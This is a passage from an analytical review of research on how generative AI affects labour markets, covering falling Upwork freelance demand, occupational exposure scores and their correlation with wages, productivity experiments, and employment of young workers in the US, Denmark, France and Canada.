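| Siddiq and Zhang | Contracts per freelancer | March 2026 | −7% (−9.6% in the last year) |

Studies that count postings find much larger falls than those that follow freelancers. One likely reason is that both samples of freelancers include only people whose profiles were still visible at the end, so they miss anyone who gave up and closed an account. Some postings also never lead to a hire. Siddiq and Zhang's percentages are approximate because they use the logarithm of one plus the number of contracts each freelancer had in a quarter, and more than half of those counts are zero.

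Siddiq and Zhang also examined what clients look for. For each quarter, they predicted a freelancer's contracts from the profile and measured how much self-description, credentials, reputation and price each contributed to the prediction. After ChatGPT, the first three contributed less in exposed categories and price contributed more. Part of the decline occurs because the contributions must add up to a total that was also falling, but that makes the rise for price more striking. If clients expect an LLM to even out the quality of the work, they have less reason to pay for a strong record. This fits Hui and colleagues' finding that good freelancers were not protected.

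### What changed with stronger models

The skill labels in *Winners and losers of generative AI* reflect what LLMs could do in November 2022. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) uses 240 real freelance projects to measure how often AI agents complete the whole job to a standard a client would accept. The best agent completed 2.5% to that standard in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Agents still failed at most projects, but some skills that needed an expert in 2022 may now belong in the substitutable group.

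*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT conversations with Upwork postings. It found that content-writing postings continued to decline, falling more than twice as fast as postings overall between the first halves of 2023 and 2025. Of 63 categories of work, 43 fit a simple substitution pattern, in which work that people do relatively often with ChatGPT loses share on Upwork and other work gains it. The comparison is purely descriptive, and it misses the first drop because it starts after ChatGPT's release. Its authors work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both have an interest in the findings.

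*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) also found a decline, using payment records from Ramp, the expense-management company where Stevens works. Among firms that bought freelance work in early 2022, freelance platforms' share of spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025. Some of that drop would have happened without AI, because the firms were selected for buying freelance work in early 2022, and many would no longer have needed it three years later.

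Stevens also estimates that the firms most reliant on freelancers spent only $0.03 more on AI for each dollar they cut from freelance work, while the next most reliant group spent $0.30 more. Neither number measures the cost of replacing a freelancer, because both leave out staff time and payments to AI companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic.

By 2025 the decline had spread well beyond writing. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports data company Vollna's counts of Upwork postings. In 2025 postings fell in 11 of 12 main categories, by 32% in writing, 20% in translation and 27% in IT and networking. In the first half of 2026 postings fell by 19.1% overall and by 29.3% for entry-level work. This fits the weak result for novices in 2023, although entry-level postings were now shrinking outright.

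These are raw counts with no control group, and a suitable one would now be hard to find. AI is also not the only possible cause. In its third-quarter results, Upwork (2026) said it was deliberately moving towards larger clients and more complex work, and that AI assistants are changing how customers find the platform.

### Del Rio-Chanona's reading: a shift in demand

In the press release, del Rio-Chanona contrasted "a clear shift in demand" with the "feared wave of job losses", and said demand for complementary skills was rising. That is a fair summary of the platform as a whole in 2023, because substitutable work was a small part of the total and postings for other work were growing.

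Whether ChatGPT caused that growth is less clear. Postings for complementary skills rose by about 12% in absolute terms, less than the 17% rise for skills that LLMs barely affect. Chatbots and machine learning are the exceptions. The release also lists critical thinking, problem-solving and interpersonal abilities as complementary skills, but the study did not measure demand for them.

The evidence since then supports part of the claim. Upwork's sales of work by freelancers with AI skills rose by 55% in a year, to $112 million of the $914 million total in the third quarter of 2026. Much of the gain for AI work seems to come from bigger projects. Chin and colleagues found that fixed budgets were 52% higher for AI-related jobs than for other jobs in the same category and month. Freelancers on hourly contracts for AI-related jobs worked 41% more hours, but posted hourly rates were only 1.5%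 higher. Upwork had advertised a much larger premium a year earlier, over 40% an hour, according to Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025), but that figure was for actual earnings across all kinds of work.

Total postings are now falling, so "a shift" no longer describes the change in the number of jobs, even if the remaining ones are larger. *AI and jobs*, a later review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and others, is more cautious than the press release. It finds substantial substitution in routine freelance work, along with signs that employers want more complex tasks.

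A shift in demand from one kind of work to another can hurt workers in the shrinking field even if total demand doesn't fall, as in the 2021 model of automation. A translator, for example, cannot simply take a machine-learning contract. Chin and colleagues cite research by Yiu and colleagues (2026) in which freelancers more exposed to AI bid outside their old fields and sought higher-value contracts, but their specialised skills limited how far they could move.

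## Which occupations are exposed to AI, and what exposure predicts

Freelance platforms cover only a small part of the labour market. For other jobs, most forecasts start from scores for each occupation's exposure to AI. *AI and jobs*, a September 2025 review by del Rio-Chanona and four colleagues, compares these scores and then examines experiments and employment data. Three of her co-authors, Ekkehard Ernst, Rossana Merola and Daniel Samaan, work at the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency. The fourth, Ole Teutloff, is the first author of the freelance study.

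### How researchers score an occupation

Most scores start with O*NET, a US government database that lists about 19,000 tasks for roughly 1,000 occupations, along with the abilities each occupation requires. Researchers then need a judgment of what AI can do, which they get in one of three ways:

- **Experts:** Frey and Osborne asked machine-learning specialists to label some occupations as automatable or not, then trained a classifier to label the rest. Felten, Raj and Seamans combined experts' ratings of AI progress, in areas such as image recognition, with crowdworkers' opinions on how closely each area relates to human abilities.
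- **Patents:** Webb extracted pairs of verbs and objects, such as "diagnose" and "disease", from the titles of AI patents and looked for the same pairs in O*NET's task descriptions.
- **LLMs:** Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, had both GPT-4 and human annotators judge whether access to an LLM would at least halve the time a person needs for a task, at the same quality.

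Researchers score an occupation by adding up the weights of its exposed tasks. Suppose a job consists of drafting reports (weight 0.5), meeting clients (0.3) and translating letters (0.2), and an LLM can halve the time for the reports and the letters. The score is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, which is the exposed share of the job's total task weight, not the probability of losing the job. If the weights were shares of working time and the LLM exactly halved the time for both tasks, the worker would save 35% of the working week. The score doesn't predict what the employer would do with that time.

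The result also depends heavily on whether it counts software built on LLMs. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that an LLM alone could significantly speed up about 15% of US workers' tasks. Including such software raised the share to between 47% and 56%.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues group this score with measures of AI's potential to replace workers, but Eloundou and colleagues say it does not distinguish helping workers from displacing them. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also object that human experts have not validated scores made by LLMs. That objection is too broad for this score, since the original study collected human ratings as well as GPT-4's.

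### Exposure and wages

The review matched the scores to the same list of US occupations and calculated how each correlates with the logarithm of the median wage:

| Exposure score | Correlation with wages |
|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | −0.56 |
| Webb | 0.27 |
| Eloundou and colleagues | 0.42 |
| Felten and colleagues | 0.54 |
| Average index | 0.30 |

Low-paid occupations are the most exposed on Frey and Osborne's score, while better-paid ones are the most exposed on the newer scores. Much of this change reflects the technology, because LLMs have since begun to overcome two things Frey and Osborne treated as obstacles to automation, creativity and social intelligence. But Frey and Osborne also asked whether machines could take over a whole occupation, whereas Felten and colleagues measured how far AI's abilities overlap with those a job requires. The reversal therefore doesn't show that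 well-paid workers are now the most likely to lose their jobs.

The correlations between wages and exposure are also moderate. Even at the highest, 0.54, wages account for only about 29% of the variation in exposure (0.54 squared). The average index combines scores that point in opposite directions, so its correlation of 0.30 depends on which scores it includes.

The scores also differ for individual occupations. Webb's five most exposed occupations include astronomers and water treatment plant operators, and Felten's include genetic counsellors and actuaries. Translators and writers are near the top of Eloundou's list, which is consistent with the fall in freelance postings for both.

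Exposure also varies between countries. Gmyrek and colleagues, using the ILO's own scores, put 5.5% of jobs in high-income countries in the category with the most potential for automation, compared with 0.4% in low-income countries. In high-income countries, the share is 8.5% for women and 3.9% for men.

### Exposure of neighbouring occupations

An occupation's own score doesn't show where its workers could move next. The 2021 network model mapped those moves by counting actual job changes. The review instead links occupations that involve the same work activities, giving more weight to activities that few occupations share.

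Management, office support, and business and finance have the highest average exposure and are near the centre of this network. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that workers in central occupations might find new work fairly easily, because many other jobs use their skills. But they also suggest that large job losses there could cut the routes that people in other occupations rely on to change careers.

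The map cannot show which effect is larger because, unlike the 2021 model, it does not include simulated job losses or vacancies. It also doesn't show whether employers would hire someone from a similar occupation. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) examine which exposed groups and places are more likely to adapt to job losses.

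### What the scores leave out

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues name five limits that apply to every exposure score:

1. The scores take the current work process as fixed. If a company stops producing a weekly report altogether, it no longer matters whether AI could have written it.
2. They include no wages, prices or investment costs, so a task can count as exposed even if a person does it more cheaply.
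3. They don't indicate whether anyone will adopt the technology.
4. They rest on the opinions of experts or AI models about what AI can do, and those opinions change.
5. Researchers have no agreed interpretation of a high score. It could mean that an occupation will disappear, that it will change, or that its workers will need retraining.

Some economists are trying to fill these gaps. In November 2026, Alex Martin Richmond of OpenAI presented the AI Jobs Transition Framework in a talk for the World Bank (2026). The framework combines technical capability with how much a job needs a human, how strongly demand responds to price, and how people use ChatGPT. ChatGPT usage is only a partial measure of adoption because it covers one company's product.

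### Productivity experiments

Experiments can test whether AI speeds up work as much as the scores imply. Researchers typically give randomly chosen participants an AI tool and compare their speed and quality with the other participants'. The review reports gains of 20–60% in controlled trials and 15–30% in field experiments in real workplaces.

In one controlled trial, Noy and Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing assignments. Those with ChatGPT took about 40% less time and got grades about 18% higher. In a field experiment by Cui and colleagues, 4,867 software developers completed 26% more tasks a week with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Someone who needs 40% less time can produce about 67% more per hour (1/0.6), so the gap between the laboratory and workplace results is wider than a direct comparison of 40% and 26% suggests.

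The ranges also leave out trials in which AI did not help. Radiologists became slower with AI support and no more accurate on average. Among 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs with an AI adviser, revenue rose 15% for strong performers and fell 8% for weak ones, with no significant effect overall. Consultants using GPT-4 on a problem beyond its abilities were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

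To make sense of such differences, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues ask four yes-or-no questions about each task:

- Does it require advanced expertise, beyond the first years of a degree or an entry-level job?
- Is the goal, or the standard of success, unclear?
- Do its parts depend on each other so closely that one failure ruins the whole?
- Does it require extensive background information, many sources or specialised tools?

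A task counts as complex if it gets at least three yes answers. Noy and Zhang's writing assignments get one, and advising the Kenyan entrepreneurs gets three. A set of legal drafting tasks gets two, so one more yes would have made them complex.

The authors conclude that over 70% of experiments study simple tasks. They count 18 trials in the text, five of them on complex tasks, which makes 72% simple, but their tables list 19, six of them on complex tasks, which makes 68%. On either count, there is much less evidence about complex tasks, which fill many professional jobs.

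Less skilled workers usually gain the most on simple tasks. In a study of 5,179 customer support agents, an AI assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15% on average and by 30% for novices. The results are mixed on complex tasks.

AI tools that help novices in an experiment may not help them in the labour market. More than two-thirds of the participants in Noy and Zhang's trial submitted ChatGPT's text unchanged, which the review calls "passive pasting". If the model's text is already good enough, an employer could get it without employing a novice.

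### Young workers in the United States

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report in their summary that US companies adopting AI reduced hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 by 13%, while effects in Denmark were smaller than 1%. The US claim does not match its source, though the Danish figure does.

The 13% comes from the 2025 version of a study of payroll records by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. It is a relative decline in employment, not hiring, among young workers in the most exposed occupations. The researchers sorted workers by occupation, not by whether their employer had adopted AI. The review's main text describes the result correctly, but the summary seems to have merged it with Hosseini and Lichtinger's finding that companies adopting generative AI hired fewer junior staff.

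Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, use records of 3.5 to 5 million employees a month from the payroll company ADP and rank occupations with Eloundou's scores. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed group is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (1 − 0.89/1.10), a larger gap than the earlier figure.

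On the simpler measure, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19%. The 13% figure is not directly comparable because it came from a regression that adjusted for changes at individual firms.

Exposure predicts much less for older workers. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations grew by about 10%, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to automate tasks, but did not fall consistently where they use it to assist their own work. Employers adjusted mostly by hiring less, and base pay showed no comparable change.

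Whether AI caused the gap is much less certain. Google economists attributed the original result to interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond, fairly convincingly, that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked and barely changes when they control for each occupation's sensitivity to rates.

The effect of education is harder to separate from that of AI. In a related comparison, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When the researchers account for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference halves to 9 points and is only weakly significant. A generally poor job market for graduates could therefore explain part of the gap. But LLMs may be especially good at the textbook knowledge that graduates bring to a first job, in which case the adjustment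 would remove part of AI's own effect. The researchers also find a similar divergence in jobs that don't require a degree, which suggests that education doesn't explain the whole gap.

Some of the difference between exposed and unexposed occupations predates ChatGPT, so the parallel-trends assumption is doubtful. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore present the 19% as a description of what happened, not as an estimate of AI's effect.

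### Denmark and the role of adoption

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) ruled out effects larger than 1% on earnings and recorded hours in Denmark. The revised paper, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), rules out only effects larger than 2%.

Researchers surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked the answers to official records. They used difference-in-differences to compare chatbot users with non-users, and workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that didn't. Chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation, often to better-paid work, but too few had changed for average earnings to rise.

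The revision also undermines the review's contrast between the two countries. Employment of early-career workers in exposed occupations has fallen in Denmark too. But it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others, which counts against the view that AI is responsible.

It doesn't rule that view out. At workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used them on the job anyway, so the control group was partly affected. An employer might also hire fewer juniors because it expects to adopt AI later, and a company that has adopted it could take business from one that hasn't. Anticipation and spillover of this kind are problems for any difference-in-differences study. The records also end in December 2024, before the more capable models of the following two years.

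Hosseini and Lichtinger's contrary finding for US companies relies on job postings that mention generative AI skills to identify which companies adopted the technology. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that such postings capture everyday chatbot use.

### France and Canada

Evidence from France resembles the American pattern. The Banque de France found in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. INSEE (2026), the national statistics institute, reported in March that employment had fallen over two years in the most exposed sectors, notably programming, even though value added in programming was rising. Fewer programmers doing more work would produce this pattern, but a correction after years of heavy hiring might look similar. The French Treasury adds that employers sometimes cite AI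 to hide other reasons for redundancies.

In a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms, Genre and Parpais found that two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees were using generative AI in early 2026. The firms expected it to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

Canadian evidence gives less support to the AI explanation. According to a Head Topics report of November 2026, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure. An earlier analysis by Mehdi and Frenette of Statistics Canada found that employment grew at all levels of exposure between November 2022 and December 2025, but generally more slowly for people under 30, according to Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*. A weak economy is a simpler explanation if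 young people are struggling in both exposed and unexposed jobs.

Ernst, one of the review's authors, said in a December 2025 interview that people tend to overestimate AI's effect on jobs. Chen reports in *AI's Impact on Jobs Is Overstated, ILO Chief Economist Says* that Ernst acknowledged young software engineers' trouble finding work but called such cases relatively minor. The US payroll data show no widespread job losses, which supports his broader point. But "relatively minor" is harder to defend for young workers, because the most exposed two-fifths of occupations accounted for 57% of 22- to 25-year-olds' jobs in those data when ChatGPT appeared.
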